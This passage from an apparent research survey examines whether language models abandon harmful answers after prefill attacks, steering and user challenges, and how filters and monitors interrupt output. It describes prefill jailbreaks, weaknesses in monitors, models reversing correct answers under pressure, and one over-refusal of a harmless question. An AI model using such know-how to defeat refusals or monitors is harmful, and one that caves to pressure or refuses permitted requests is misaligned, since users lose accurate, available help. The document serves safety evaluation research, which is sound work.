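Coalson and Hong looked more closely at the first few tokens, using prefills of 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 tokens to test their own training method. The method finds a direction in the model's activations (the numbers the model computes internally at each token) that refusal depends on, removes it, and trains the model to refuse without it. It repeats this ten times so that refusal no longer depends on a single direction. The training data pairs every harmful request with an ordinary refusal from the first word, so the model never practises abandoning an answer it has started.

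It still improved recovery. Averaged over five models and five prefill lengths, the share of harmful answers fell from 49.6% to 21.7%, but the results varied widely by model. For Gemma2-2B, Gemma2-9B and Qwen2.5-14B, the share was at most 5.5% and hardly changed between prefills of 5 and 25 tokens. For Llama3-8B, it stayed between 83.5% and 87.5%, which accounts for about 17 of the 21.7 points in the average.

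Llama3-8B's result is odd because, after the same training, it was the most robust of the five models against attacks in the user's prompt, giving harmful answers in only 0.5% of cases. Evidently a model can become very good at refusing from the first word while remaining very bad at recovering from a harmful answer at the fifth word. A low overall rate of harmful answers therefore doesn't imply that a model can repair them, so evaluators have to measure repair directly.

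The two sets of results also seem to disagree about how often models recover. Zhang and colleagues found refusals after fewer than 10% of 25-token prefills, while Coalson and Hong's untrained models gave harmful answers only about half the time. Differences in the models and prefilled texts may explain much of the gap, but recovery was also measured differently. Zhang and colleagues counted refusal phrases, while Coalson and Hong used a classifier to judge whether the answer was harmful. An answer that becomes vague or moves to general safety advice counts as a failure to recover under the first method and as a recovery under the second.

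### Length, commitment and harm

A short prefill may contain no harmful content. Coalson and Hong's prefills were the opening words of an answer that agrees to help, so a model that refuses after five such words is only going back on its agreement to help. Long answers tend to start with an overview of what they will cover, so Zhang and colleagues' curves may also be steepest before much harmful content has appeared.

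The wording of an offer to help can greatly affect whether refusal can be restored. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026), researchers tried to restore refusal after a prefill by adding a direction associated with harm to the model's activations. At the same strength, this worked in 86% of cases after a one-word agreement, but in only 6% to 12% after a sentence that promised detailed instructions. The longer prefill was only about a dozen tokens, but it also committed the model to much more, and a curve plotted against length alone can't separate the effect of length from the effect of commitment.

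Evaluators could separate the effect of a prefill's length from the effect of how much it promises by writing prefills of equal length that promise more or less. They could also mark the first harmful token in each prefill, using the sentence-by-sentence method that finds the onset in ordinary answers. If the harm starts at token 60 of a 100-token prefill, the prefill contains 40 tokens of harmful text, and a model that recovers ten tokens after the prefill ends has a repair delay of 50 tokens. Counting from the first harmful token would make results from different test sets easier to compare, because some answers reach the harmful part much sooner than others.

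### What a 50-token search misses

Besides having the usual weaknesses of phrase lists, the short search misses later changes in a response. A model that first refuses at the 60th token after the prefill counts as never having recovered, and one that refuses at the 20th token but resumes the harmful answer at the 60th counts as a success.

Late repairs could add up to more than the curves suggest. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model has a 1% chance of beginning a repair in each stretch of 50 tokens. It would look like a complete failure at every depth. The harmful answers that Zhang and colleagues cut their prefills from averaged more than 3,500 tokens, or 70 such stretches. If r is the chance of repair in each stretch and the stretches are independent, the chance of at least one repair in k of them is

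1 − (1 − r)ᵏ = 1 − 0.99⁷⁰ ≈ 0.50

So the model would begin a repair in about half of its long answers. The true figure would probably be lower because the stretches are not independent, since the model would repair easily on some requests and never on others. A measured rate of 0.0% does not rule out a chance of this size, because JailbreakBench has only 100 requests, and finding no refusals among them is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

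However, Zhang and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes continued a harmful prefill for more than 4,000 tokens. These individual cases don't show how often the model stopped before that point. To measure that, evaluators would have to let every continuation run to its end and have a judge mark where each repair begins. A repair 2,000 tokens in may do little to protect anyone, but it should still count when measuring where models repair.

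### Text the model did not write

By the 1977 definition, a prefill is another party's talk. This matters because Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, found that some models do not treat inserted text exactly like their own, though the main experiment avoided harmful prefills. A model that abandons a harmful prefill may be reacting to the harm or to signs that it did not write the text, and its behavior looks the same in either case.

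They used trivial preferences instead, such as whether the model would choose indie games or blockbusters. For each model, they kept only the questions, out of 1,527, that it answered the same way in all seven rewordings. They then prefilled an argument for the opposite choice. In the version closest to a harmful prefill, the argument formed the first 25 or so words of the answer and was cut off mid-sentence. Other versions placed it in the model's reasoning or in an earlier turn.

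Wang and colleagues measured *detection*, whether the model, when asked afterwards, identifies part of its text as inserted by someone else, and *resistance*, whether its final position goes against the prefill. One often occurred without the other. With prefilled answers, Claude Opus 4.5 detected the insertion but went along with it in 28% of cases, and resisted without detecting it in another 12%. It never identified text it had written itself as inserted. Across all the models, versions and directions of argument, the correlation between detection and resistance was only 0.08.

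Resistance depended mostly on the prefill's content, while mismatched style mainly affected detection. The odds that a model would resist were 6.5 to 32.4 times higher when the prefill went against the model's usual preference than when the prefill supported that preference. In safety tests, a harmful prefill nearly always goes against what the model would have done. Zhang and colleagues' models refused almost every AdvBench request without a prefill, so a model that turns away from a prefill may be returning to the answer it would have given anyway.

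When a model starts a harmful answer on its own, rather than from a prefill, it has usually misread the request or been persuaded by the user, so it may have no refusal to return to. If so, prefill tests overstate how often models recover from their own lapses. The tests could also understate it, since a model's own harmful text might be more tentative than a prefill and easier to abandon. Nobody appears to have compared the two on matched harmful text. High recovery rates need more caution than near-zero ones, which can't have been inflated by much.

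Wang and colleagues also tried transcripts in which earlier turns describe seriously misaligned actions. Claude Opus 4.5 disowned 88% of these when asked, but the false alarm rate is unknown because there were no real transcripts of that kind from the same model for comparison. In a separate test with harmless coding transcripts, the testing software had left hidden formatting tags in messages from another model, GPT-5.2. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the tags as a clue, and removing them changed the results substantially. Anyone running a prefill test should check the raw text that reaches the model for such traces.

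### Recovery rates and spontaneous repairs

A recovery rate at depth d resembles the hazard at that depth. An evaluator can't tell from a recovery curve how long a model usually takes to correct itself without also knowing how often the model reaches each depth unaided. That frequency depends on the requests the model gets and how it begins its answers.

Prefilled curves avoid a selection effect that can distort hazards calculated from the model's own answers. A hazard can fall simply because the easily repaired answers leave the pool first. With prefills, the evaluator tests the same requests at every depth. When Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate falls between a short prefill and one of 100 tokens, the cause must therefore be something about the longer text, such as its length, harmfulness or degree of commitment.

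Evaluators could check the two kinds of measurement against each other. When a model has written some harmful answers of its own, they could cut those answers off at several depths, let the model continue from each cut, and compare its recovery rates with those from standard prefills on the same requests. The cut answers would match the model's own style, and the requests would be ones it does answer. A large difference in rates would show that the choice of text matters a lot, though the sample would be small for the models that are hardest to provoke.

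### Who can still run the test

Newer results from developers are much less detailed than these curves. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic mentions minor regressions in susceptibility to prefills compared with Sonnet 4.6. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists prefill susceptibility as one of many scores from an automated audit. A single score can show that one model is better than another, but not whether either recovers after 20 tokens or 2,000. No published curve of recovery against depth appears to cover the leading models of 2026.

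Outsiders would now struggle to produce one. In 2025, Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* still recommended prefilling to developers as a way to control the format of an answer. Anthropic dropped support for prefilling with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, according to its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, released in June, return an error if a developer tries it. Anthropic also retired Claude Sonnet 4 that month, so researchers who want to repeat Zhang and colleagues' measurements have to apply for access.

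Kien Do, of the security company Trend Micro, says that OpenAI and Amazon's Bedrock service also block prefills. Other providers still accept them, and Wang and colleagues found 22 models that did so through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers. Blocking prefills stops users from exploiting a weakness in recovery but doesn't change the model, so if it begins a harmful answer for some other reason, it will be no more likely to stop.

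Developers can still run these tests on their own models, as the system cards show. Everyone else mainly tests open-weight models, which support prefilling natively (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026, *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*). Recovery matters most in these models, because whoever runs one controls the start of its answers and can switch off any monitor around it.

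## What sets a repair off

A prefill test shows whether a model abandons a harmful answer, but not what made it stop. The trigger could be the text the model has already written, since each word becomes part of its input. It could also be an internal state that the text does not yet show, such as a plan for the next sentence, or an outside signal, such as a user's objection. A model that relies on its own text can begin a repair only after writing something harmful, whereas an internal trigger could in principle work earlier.

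Researchers can't easily tell whether the text or the model's internal state sets off a repair, because the model computes its activations from the request and the text so far. The same request and text produce the same activations, apart from rounding errors. Researchers can separate the two effects only by intervening, for example by changing the activations while keeping the words the same.

### Pushing a model off topic

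McKenzie and colleagues interfered by *steering*, which means adding a chosen direction to a model's activations at every token it generates. They took their directions from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into thousands of features, many of which match a recognisable topic. Steering along a feature's direction w with strength b changes the activations a to a + bw. They asked five Llama and Gemma models 38 everyday questions, such as how to fold a fitted sheet, and steered each answer towards an unrelated topic.

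In one example, Llama-3.3-70B answered a question about how to calculate probability while being steered towards human body positions. It first advised standing with feet together, leaning forward and counting each "zap" in the body. Then, with the steering still on, it broke off with "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability fairly well, apart from a stray reference to a law of optics.

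The researchers tuned the steering strength for each feature until first attempts scored about 30 out of 100, because weak steering hardly changed the answers and strong steering produced gibberish. A judge model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, scored the attempts and split an answer into separate attempts wherever the steered model wrote that it was starting again. Each restart counts as the initiation of a repair. The repair counts as a success if the last attempt scores higher than the first, which is a lenient standard because an answer can improve slightly and still be bad.

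Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered answers and improved in 3.8%, so about half of its restarts succeeded. The other four models restarted in at most 1.2%. The judge found no restarts in 7,892 unsteered answers, which rules out a mere verbal habit. The effect doesn't depend on the autoencoder, since 3.6% of answers still restarted and improved when the steering directions came from random Wikipedia articles.

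### The text alone is enough

Steering changed what the model wrote as well as its activations, so the model could have been responding to its own text rather than detecting the interference with its activations.

To check, McKenzie and colleagues kept the text and removed the steering. They took the first 500 to 2,000 characters of steered, off-topic answers and used them as prefills for the same model without steering. It restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, depending on the length, and about 95% of those restarts improved the answer. With steering on and no prefill, the model restarted in only 2% to 3% of answers to the same questions, and about half of those restarts helped. (This is below the earlier 7.4% because the test needed long off-topic openings, which excluded questions where the model had corrected itself early.)

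Off-topic text can therefore trigger a repair without any disturbance inside the model. Steering seems to have made repair harder, perhaps because it kept the wrong topic likely both before and after the restart.

The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. The prefills came from answers that the steered model eventually corrected, so their text may be more likely than usual to prompt a correction. The figures for the steered model are also approximate, because the researchers did not keep separate counts for each length. Neither problem affects the finding that text alone is enough to set off a repair.

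A textual trigger can be enough to set off a repair without being necessary, so an internal trigger could also exist. The table lists restart rates by what the model had written and whether steering was on.

| Text so far | Steering off | Steering on |
|---|---|---|
| On topic | 0% | Not counted |
| Off topic | 7.0–13.5% | 2–3% |

If a steered model restarts while everything it has written is still on topic, the text can't be the cause, which would point to an internal trigger. The cell for this condition has no figure. McKenzie and colleagues created this condition for another purpose and scored only how relevant the answers were.

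The experiment was meant to find out why the model stays on topic after a restart while the steering still pushes it away. It compared three steered texts for 447 episodes, using a simple relevance score. The model's continuation averaged 8.7 with no prefix and 30.4 after an on-topic prefix of the same length as the model's own corrected text. The corrected text itself averaged 54.5.

Recent on-topic words thus account for roughly half of the improvement. The rest might come from the wording of the correction, since explicitly rejecting the wrong topic could influence the continuation more than ordinary relevant text does, or from some internal process that the restart triggers. Selection may also contribute, because the study includes only restarts that improved the answer but did not filter the continuations after the on-topic prefix in this way.

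### Removing features and adding an instruction

McKenzie and colleagues also looked for the parts of Llama-3.3-70B involved in restarting. They paired each question with its proper answer and then with an answer to a different question, and found 26 features whose activity differed between the two sets. They then set these features to zero while steering the model. The table shows the effect and two comparisons.

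| Steered Llama-3.3-70B | Restarted | Restarted and improved |
|---|---|---|
| No other change | 7.4% | 3.8% |
| 26 selected features removed | 5.5% | 2.8% |
| 26 random features of similar activity removed | 7.9% | 4.2% |
| Instruction to monitor itself added | 31.7% | 14.8% |

Removing the selected features cut restarts by a quarter, while first attempts scored about the same as before. Removing random features did not reduce restarts, so the effect is specific to the selected ones. Restarts also fell on 20 new questions, from 9.6% to 5.9%. But each condition had fewer than 240 answers, so the drop was only from 23 restarts to 14, which could be chance.

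Only about half of the 26 features were clearly more active in off-topic text, but removing either that group or the others reduced restarts. This effect isn't evidence of an internal trigger, because a model needs some internal machinery to process its own words, and removing part of it would reduce repairs that the text had triggered. The timing isn't evidence of one either. The features were 4.4 times as active during off-topic passages as in answers without a restart, and their activity began to change before the model wrote "wait", but the off-topic text was already there by then.

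The instruction told the model to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic. This made restarts over four times as common, but the share that succeeded stayed at about half. Fine-tuning a smaller model on examples of self-correction had a similar effect. The instruction comes from outside the model, but it comes before anything has gone wrong, so it does not initiate a repair. It makes the model more likely to begin one, or perhaps just more likely to write "wait". Evaluators who use such an instruction should also test it on answers that need no repair, to count false alarms.

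### Irrelevant text and harmful text

All these experiments tested how models repair irrelevant content. McKenzie and colleagues state on their web page about the study that they did not test steering towards harmful content and do not know whether the same features would counteract it.

The results may not carry over to unsafe continuations. A model can detect that a passage about body positions doesn't fit a question about probability by comparing the two, but a harmful answer to a harmful request has no such mismatch. If Llama-3.3-70B restarts because its text has drifted away from the question, the same process would not stop clear, relevant burglary instructions.

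### Same words, different reactions

Other experiments show that the words alone do not settle whether a model repairs them. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed the same mistake either in the user's message or at the start of the model's answer. In a simple case, the mistake was that 1 + 1 is 3. When the user had written it, the model corrected it, but when it was in the model's own turn, the model just ended its answer. Tsui measured the difference as

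blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn) / (accuracy with the error in the user's turn)

If a model reaches the right answer in 80% of cases when the user makes the error, but in 28% when the error is in its own turn, its blind spot is 65%, the relative drop between the two rates. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without special training in reasoning.

Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. The word appears in the model's turn, but by the 1977 definition the evaluator has begun the repair and the model only completes it. In two small models, Tsui also raised the correction rate by steering the activations towards the state they were in when the error came from the user. The text stayed the same, so here changing the internal state was enough to trigger a repair.

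The inserted errors in these experiments probably exaggerate the blind spot. When Tsui put models' own errors into a user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. An error in the user's message also comes with a fresh turn in which to answer it, so the comparison changes two things at once. The experiments used mistakes in maths and logic, but the pattern still resembles the one Zhang and colleagues found for harm, where a Gemma model called its prefilled answer harmful when asked but almost never stopped by itself.

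In *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025) studied a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, at the point just before it writes "wait". They identified 50 features that made the word more likely and 50 that made it less likely, then steered with each one from the same point in one answer about prime numbers. Strengthening the suppressing features delayed the next "wait", and weakening them made it come sooner. Strengthening the promoting features often just produced strings of "wait wait wait", so some of them may control the word itself and have little to do with a decision to reconsider.

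*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a more telling case because the experiment changed the model's state before the trouble occurred. Researchers showed Claude Opus 4.1 a sentence, asked for the first word that came to mind, and forced it to answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When asked afterwards whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called it an accident. It did so less often if the researchers had added the representation of "bread" to its activations while it processed the original sentence. Adding it after the forced word had no such effect. The text of the conversation was the same either way, so how often the model disowned the word depended partly on its earlier internal state. A user's question still prompted this repair, and the trouble was one odd word.

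### Challenges from a user

Lachenmaier and colleagues tested outside triggers on a much larger scale. They gave five models 2,511 solvable maths problems and 2,600 unsolvable ones, then challenged each answer in three ways: by asking "Are you sure?", by asking whether the specific answer was correct, and by suggesting a different answer, always 36.

Their numbering of repair positions starts from the user's question, so the question is first, the model's answer second, the challenge third and the model's reply fourth. This suits the unsolvable problems, where the original trouble is in the question and a model that points this out in its answer is repairing the user's turn. For safety, the trouble source is the harmful passage in the model's answer, so the same challenge comes in "the other party's next turn". If the model then corrects itself, this is other-initiated self-repair whether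 positions are counted from the question or from the harmful passage.

The models reacted very differently. The table covers the solvable problems, and each range shows the variation between the three challenges.

| Model | Right answers kept | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.2–99.5% | About 5–10% |
| Phi-4 | 97.0–99.7% | About 5–10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.0–98.3% | 11.8–23.5% |
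| Mistral-7B | 63.1–92.2% | At most 62.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 56.6–69.1% | 62–70% |

When challenged, GPT-4o rarely corrected a wrong answer and almost never abandoned a right one. The DeepSeek model corrected most of its wrong answers but also abandoned at least 30% of its right ones, which suggests that it was responding more to the challenge than to whether its answer was wrong. The correction rates for the strongest models are based on few cases, since Claude gave only about 50 wrong answers.

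Claude was easier to sway on the unsolvable problems. After an unsuitable answer, it changed to a suitable one in 34% to 46% of cases when the user asked if it was sure, but in 13% when the user suggested 36. In all, it answered 36 to unsolvable problems 1,127 times. GPT-4o did not tend to adopt the number.

A safety test of user challenges therefore needs both columns of the table. If a model withdraws harmful instructions whenever a user objects, evaluators should also check whether it withdraws harmless ones, and whether "Are you sure?" makes it take back a refusal. A model that reverses its answer after any challenge would score very well on withdrawing harmful instructions, but its refusals could also be easy to reverse.

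The nearest evidence on harmful content comes from *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2024), in which small models revised toxic text over five rounds. Mistral-7B's answers had an average toxicity score of 0.053 at first. The score fell to 0.043 when the model received only a general instruction to avoid toxic content, and to 0.022 when a second model commented on its answers. But Mistral picked the less toxic of two of its own answers less often than its success at revising would suggest, so it could improve an answer after an outside prompt without reliably recognising the improvement.

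### Filters that cut an answer off

When a user challenges an answer, the model still makes the repair. When a filter halts an answer, the filter both starts and completes the repair. Conversation analysts call this other-initiated other-repair, the kind people use least. It counts as a success of the whole system, not of the model. If the software instead sends the model a warning and the model rewrites its answer, the repair is other-initiated but the model completes it.

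Filters differ in how much of the harmful text reaches the reader. *From Judgment to Interference* describes a monitor that checks every token and stops the answer once the number of harmful tokens passes a set threshold, so the design allows some delay. *SentGuard* holds back each sentence until a classifier approves it. The reader may never see the trouble source, much as a listener never hears a word that a speaker corrects silently, although here the correction comes from outside the model writing the answer.

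*HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) points out that a filter that reacts to the opening of an answer may interrupt legitimate educational material, while one that acts only when harm is certain may let usable instructions through. It also notes that nearly every harmful answer in typical test collections is harmful from its first token, so a filter can score well by classifying the user's request and ignoring the answer. Testing whether a filter responds to the harmful passage itself requires answers that start safely and become harmful later.

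*Kelp* (2025) describes an add-on filter that checks a model's activations for signs of harm as the model writes. The information comes from inside the model, but the add-on acts on it, so the repair is still other-initiated. A coding sheet therefore needs one field for who began the repair and another for what information set it off.

### A proposed test with harmful text

No published study appears to have applied the controls from the steering experiment to harmful content. An evaluator could do so with an open-weight model and a set of harmful requests, using the five conditions below. The prefills would all be the same length. For the burglary request, the harmful prefill would contain actual instructions, and the harmless prefill would contain general remarks about door locks.

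| Prefill | Steering | What could trigger a repair |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Off | Only the request; repairs here set the baseline |
| Harmful | Off | The text |
| Harmful | On, towards the harmful topic | The text or the internal state |
| Harmless | On, towards the harmful topic | The internal state, until the model writes something harmful |
| Harmful, then a user's objection | Off | The objection or the text |

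The harmless prefill with steering on is the condition missing from the original study. Only repairs that begin before the first harmful token would count as evidence of an internal trigger, so the evaluator would have to mark that token in every answer. If these repairs are no more common than with steering off, the experiment provides no evidence that the model reacts to anything except its text.

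The easiest way to steer a safety-trained model into writing harmful text is to suppress the direction associated with refusal, but this would also suppress the repairs that the experiment is meant to count. Adding a direction that represents harm could instead increase repairs, since doing so restored refusals in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*. A direction for the subject matter, such as locks and how to open them, is a safer choice. Steering with a random direction of the same strength would show whether any disturbance of the activations causes restarts.

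A harmful prefill may also stand out simply because the model did not write it, which is the problem Wang and colleagues raised. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) found that models process their own text differently from another model's, even when nobody asks them about the text. They measured *entropy*, which is low when a model puts most of its probability on a few possible next tokens. Five models from different developers each had lower entropy on their own answers than on another model's answers to the same questions. In Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, they traced part of the effect to an internal measure of how unexpected the latest token was.

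An unsteered model is likely to assign low probability to text that the same model produced under steering. Some of the restarts McKenzie and colleagues saw after off-topic prefills may therefore have been reactions to improbable text in general. To control for this, the evaluator could choose harmful and harmless prefills that have about the same average probability per token under the unsteered model. Any remaining difference in repair rates would be easier to attribute to the harm.

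The sample size needed depends on the repair rates being compared. If the true rates in two conditions are 2.5% and 10%, similar to those with and without steering in the original prefill test, about 160 answers per condition give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. Removing internal features had a smaller effect, lowering the repair rate from 7.4% to 5.5%, and detecting a difference of that size takes about 2,600 answers per condition.

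## Whether repairs wait for the end of a sentence

In the invented burglary answer, the repair begins with "Actually", the first word of a new sentence. The model may have detected the harm only at that point, or it may have detected it many tokens earlier and finished its sentence first. The repair delay is 73 tokens either way, so it doesn't show whether the model needs to get better at detecting harm or to become able to stop mid-sentence.

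Kim, Park and Choi (2026) found in *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* that refusals in real answers tend to appear only after the model has completed its current sentence, which fits both explanations. One closely studied case favours early detection. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic researchers traced the features active in Claude 3.5 Haiku as it began a harmful answer and then refused. They report that the model detected the danger well before it changed course, and that features promoting grammar and consistency kept the sentence going. This was a single answer, and the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, so the result doesn't show how common the pattern is.

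### Levelt's test on human speakers

Levelt found the same ambiguity in speech. He began with his Main Interruption Rule, under which speakers stop "immediately upon detecting the occasion of repair", allowing for a lag of about 200 milliseconds. If the rule is right, grammar should not affect where speakers stop once they notice a problem. Many do stop at grammatically awkward points. One said "over the grey sphere a" before restarting with "right of the grey sphere".

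Levelt tested whether speakers still prefer to finish a phrase when they can. He used repairs in which the speaker had continued for at least a syllable past the trouble, and excluded those that broke off inside a word. For each repair, he picked another utterance at random from the same speaker's description of the same pattern, counted the same number of words into it, and checked whether that point ended a phrase. This gave 199 usable pairs. The interruptions fell at the end of a phrase in 66% of cases and the comparison points in 58%, a small but statistically significant difference.

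These speakers may have noticed the trouble but finished the phrase before stopping, which would break the rule. Or they may have stopped at once, and people notice more trouble near the ends of phrases. To test this, Levelt looked at 400 repairs in which the speaker stopped straight after the trouble word. These speakers had not kept talking, so if doing so explained the 66%, fewer of their interruptions should have fallen at phrase ends, but 74% did. Levelt concluded that the rule holds and that people detect trouble better towards the end of a phrase.

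An immediate interruption comes right after the trouble word, so it falls at a phrase end whenever that word is the last in its phrase. In these descriptions, 329 of the 472 wrong colour names (about 70%) ended their phrase. The 58% baseline comes from other points in the speech and doesn't account for this, so much of the 74% may reflect where speakers make mistakes.

Levelt's other analysis is more convincing because it includes the errors that nobody repaired. Speakers corrected 57% of the wrong colour names at the end of a phrase, but as few as about 15% of those further from the end. They might still have noticed some of the earlier errors and let them pass, since Levelt could tell that a speaker had noticed an error only if the speaker repaired it.

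Levelt found one exception to the rule. Speakers tend to finish a word if it is correct. They broke off inside the trouble word in 23% of repairs to errors, but in only 7% of repairs to wording that was merely vague or unsuitable. Levelt suggests that cutting a word short signals to the listener that the word is wrong. So people do sometimes carry on after noticing trouble, but in this case only to the end of a word.

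### Having a correction ready

Later work on timing suggests that speakers can also wait until they have a correction ready. In *Temporal aspects of self-monitoring for speech errors*, Nooteboom and Quené (2019) had Dutch speakers repeat four-word tongue twisters quickly, then measured the gap between breaking off and starting the correction. Speakers started the correction with no gap more often than a smooth distribution would predict, and Nooteboom and Quené infer that speakers often have the correction ready by the time they stop.

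In the second of Nooteboom and Quené's two experiments, the correction followed without any gap in only about 8% of repairs to errors at the start of a word and 2% of repairs to errors in the middle. Most gaps were longer, centred on roughly 150 milliseconds for the first kind and 200 for the second. Nooteboom and Quené also cite evidence that speakers can stop very quickly after detecting an error but sometimes delay stopping, for instance because they have no correction yet. On this account, Levelt's rule gives the earliest moment a speaker might stop, but the speaker can also stop later.

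A model cannot pause silently before a repair, so the token after the last harmful one is already part of the repair. If the model needs more computation before it can retract, and doesn't reason in writing first, it can get it only by writing more tokens. These might be "wait, no" or the rest of the harmful sentence. If the model finishes the sentence, an observer could not tell whether it needed the extra computation or simply tends to finish sentences.

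Human speakers also have a reason to repair quickly that models lack, because a model keeps its turn until it ends its answer. *The Relevance of Repair to Syntax-for-Conversation* (Schegloff, 1979) reports that people most often interrupt the sentence that contains the trouble, and that most repairs to a particular word or phrase begin within two words of it. Schegloff explains this by turn-taking. Somebody else may start to speak at the end of a sentence, so a speaker who wants to be sure of making the repair has to begin before then.

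The model's training data probably also contains few mid-sentence repairs, since writers usually delete their false starts before anyone reads them. We would expect a model trained largely on edited prose to begin its repairs with a new sentence, whether it detects harm quickly or slowly.

### Why a full stop makes any change easier

Ordinary sentence structure alone could make repairs cluster at sentence starts. Grammar leaves few options for the next word in the middle of a sentence, but almost anything can follow a full stop, and words that open a refusal, such as "however" or "I", are common there.

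Suppose that harmful text multiplies the odds of a refusal word by 20 wherever it occurs. If p is the probability of such a word without that push, the new probability is

p′ = 20p / (1 − p + 20p)

Mid-sentence, p might be 0.0001, and the push would raise it to only 0.002. After a full stop, p might be 0.05, and the same push would raise it to about 0.51. These invented figures show how a model could respond to harm equally strongly at every token and still repair almost entirely at sentence starts, without detecting the harm late or holding back a repair until the sentence ends.

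The activations also change at sentence boundaries when the text is harmless. He, Homan and Hinzen (2026) ran ordinary stories through a language model and found that its activations shifted more than usual after a sentence ended (*Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics*). Measures of the text, such as how many grammatical links were still open, accounted for only part of the changes around boundaries. The boundary itself explained some of the rest, though it added much less to predictions of how surprising the next token would be. A measure of harm that jumps at a full stop may therefore be detecting a general shift that also occurs in harmless text.

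The role of punctuation varies between models too. Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, trained three models to answer short logic questions, then set some of their activations to zero. In one test they removed only the activations at full stops and question marks, and in another they kept only those. For GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the punctuation was both necessary and sufficient for good answers in five of 12 layers. This was true of one layer in 24 for a DeepSeek model and none for Google's Gemma. In some models, then, a full stop may hold a summary of the sentence before it, which could make a harm signal peak there. Evaluators can't assume that a boundary effect in one model will appear in another.

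The tendency to finish a sentence can also prolong a refusal. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), a set of informal research notes, describes a case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku began to refuse a harmless safety question, then finished the sentence by declining a harmful request that the user had never made. The researchers think the opening words of the refusal led the model to keep refusing until the sentence ended.

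### Adapting the test to harmful answers

Nobody seems to have run Levelt's test on a model's repairs, so what follows is a proposal. The test depends on marking exactly where each repair starts. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* has a suitable rule for refusals, in which the annotator copies the first few words of the clause that declines, even if it comes mid-sentence. In "I can help with writing, but I cannot write fake reviews", the refusal starts at "but". A coder who marked the start of the sentence instead would make the refusal falsely appear to begin at a sentence boundary.

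Coders would also have to find the first harmful word, because the sentence-by-sentence method is too coarse for this test.

The evaluator also needs matched positions in answers without a repair. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) cuts a text after each sentence and has the model write the rest ten times. An evaluator could similarly cut a repaired answer just before its harmful passage, generate new continuations, and keep the ones that are harmful and never repaired. If the original repair began 40 tokens after the cut, the evaluator would check whether the 40th token of each continuation starts a sentence. When sentences are 20 tokens long, about 5% of tokens start one. Levelt's baseline was 58%, because the phrases in his descriptions were short. Repairs that cluster at sentence starts should therefore be much easier to detect in a model's answers.

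Following Levelt, the evaluator would then compare repairs made after short and long delays. If models detect harm but finish the sentence before repairing it, repairs after long delays should start new sentences more often. But harmful passages may tend to start early in a sentence. Few new sentences would then start within the next ten tokens, so repairs after short delays would mostly fall mid-sentence even if models don't wait for the sentence to end.

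Hazards correct for this by dividing the number of repairs that begin at each kind of position by the number of positions where one could have begun. Suppose a set of harmful answers contains 2,000 sentence starts at which the model has not yet begun a repair, and 38,000 other such positions. If the model begins 60 repairs at the sentence starts and 38 at the other positions, the hazards are 0.03 and 0.001, a ratio of 30. The evaluator can calculate that ratio separately for short and long delays. If almost no repairs begin in mid-sentence, which the finding by Kim and colleagues makes quite possible, the ratio will be very large for both groups and the comparison will be uninformative.

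In that case the evaluator still has evidence that Levelt lacked. A *probe*, a simple classifier trained to predict one property from a model's activations, can estimate harmfulness at every token, including those before a repair.

| What the probe shows | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| The harm signal rises in mid-sentence, and the repair starts with the next sentence | The model registers the harm early and finishes the sentence |
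| The signal rises only at the full stop | The model registers the harm late, much as Levelt concluded for speakers |
| The signal rises just as early and as high in answers without a repair | Registering the harm is not enough to set off a repair |
| The signal also rises at full stops in harmless answers | The probe is partly reading the boundary |

The first row would still not show whether grammar delayed the repair or the model was using the extra tokens to prepare a retraction. A probe can also detect information that the model doesn't use, so an early rise is weaker evidence than it looks.

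The evaluator could compare refusals with harmless corrections by collecting answers in which the same model corrects a date or a sum and calculating the same ratio of hazards. If those corrections are as concentrated at sentence starts as refusals are, the effect is a general feature of how the model writes, and safety training is probably not its source.

Sentence boundaries may already affect the results of prefill tests. Zhang and colleagues cut harmful answers at fixed numbers of tokens, and most of these cuts fall mid-sentence. A model might then spend much of the 50-token search window finishing a long sentence and refuse too late to be counted. Two sets of answers with different sentence lengths could therefore give different recovery rates at the same depth. Evaluators could check for this effect by cutting each answer twice, once at a full stop and once a few tokens before it, and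 reporting the two rates separately.

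## Repairs made in the reasoning before the answer

Reasoning models, such as DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss, write a long working text before they answer. They generate this text, usually called the reasoning or chain of thought, one token at a time, and a marker separates it from the answer. A model can therefore draft a harmful plan and drop it before the answer begins. For the burglary request, invented reasoning might run:

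> They want to get into a locked house. The back door is usually the weak point, so I could start with [instructions left out]. Wait, this is a neighbour's house, and nothing suggests they have permission. I should decline.

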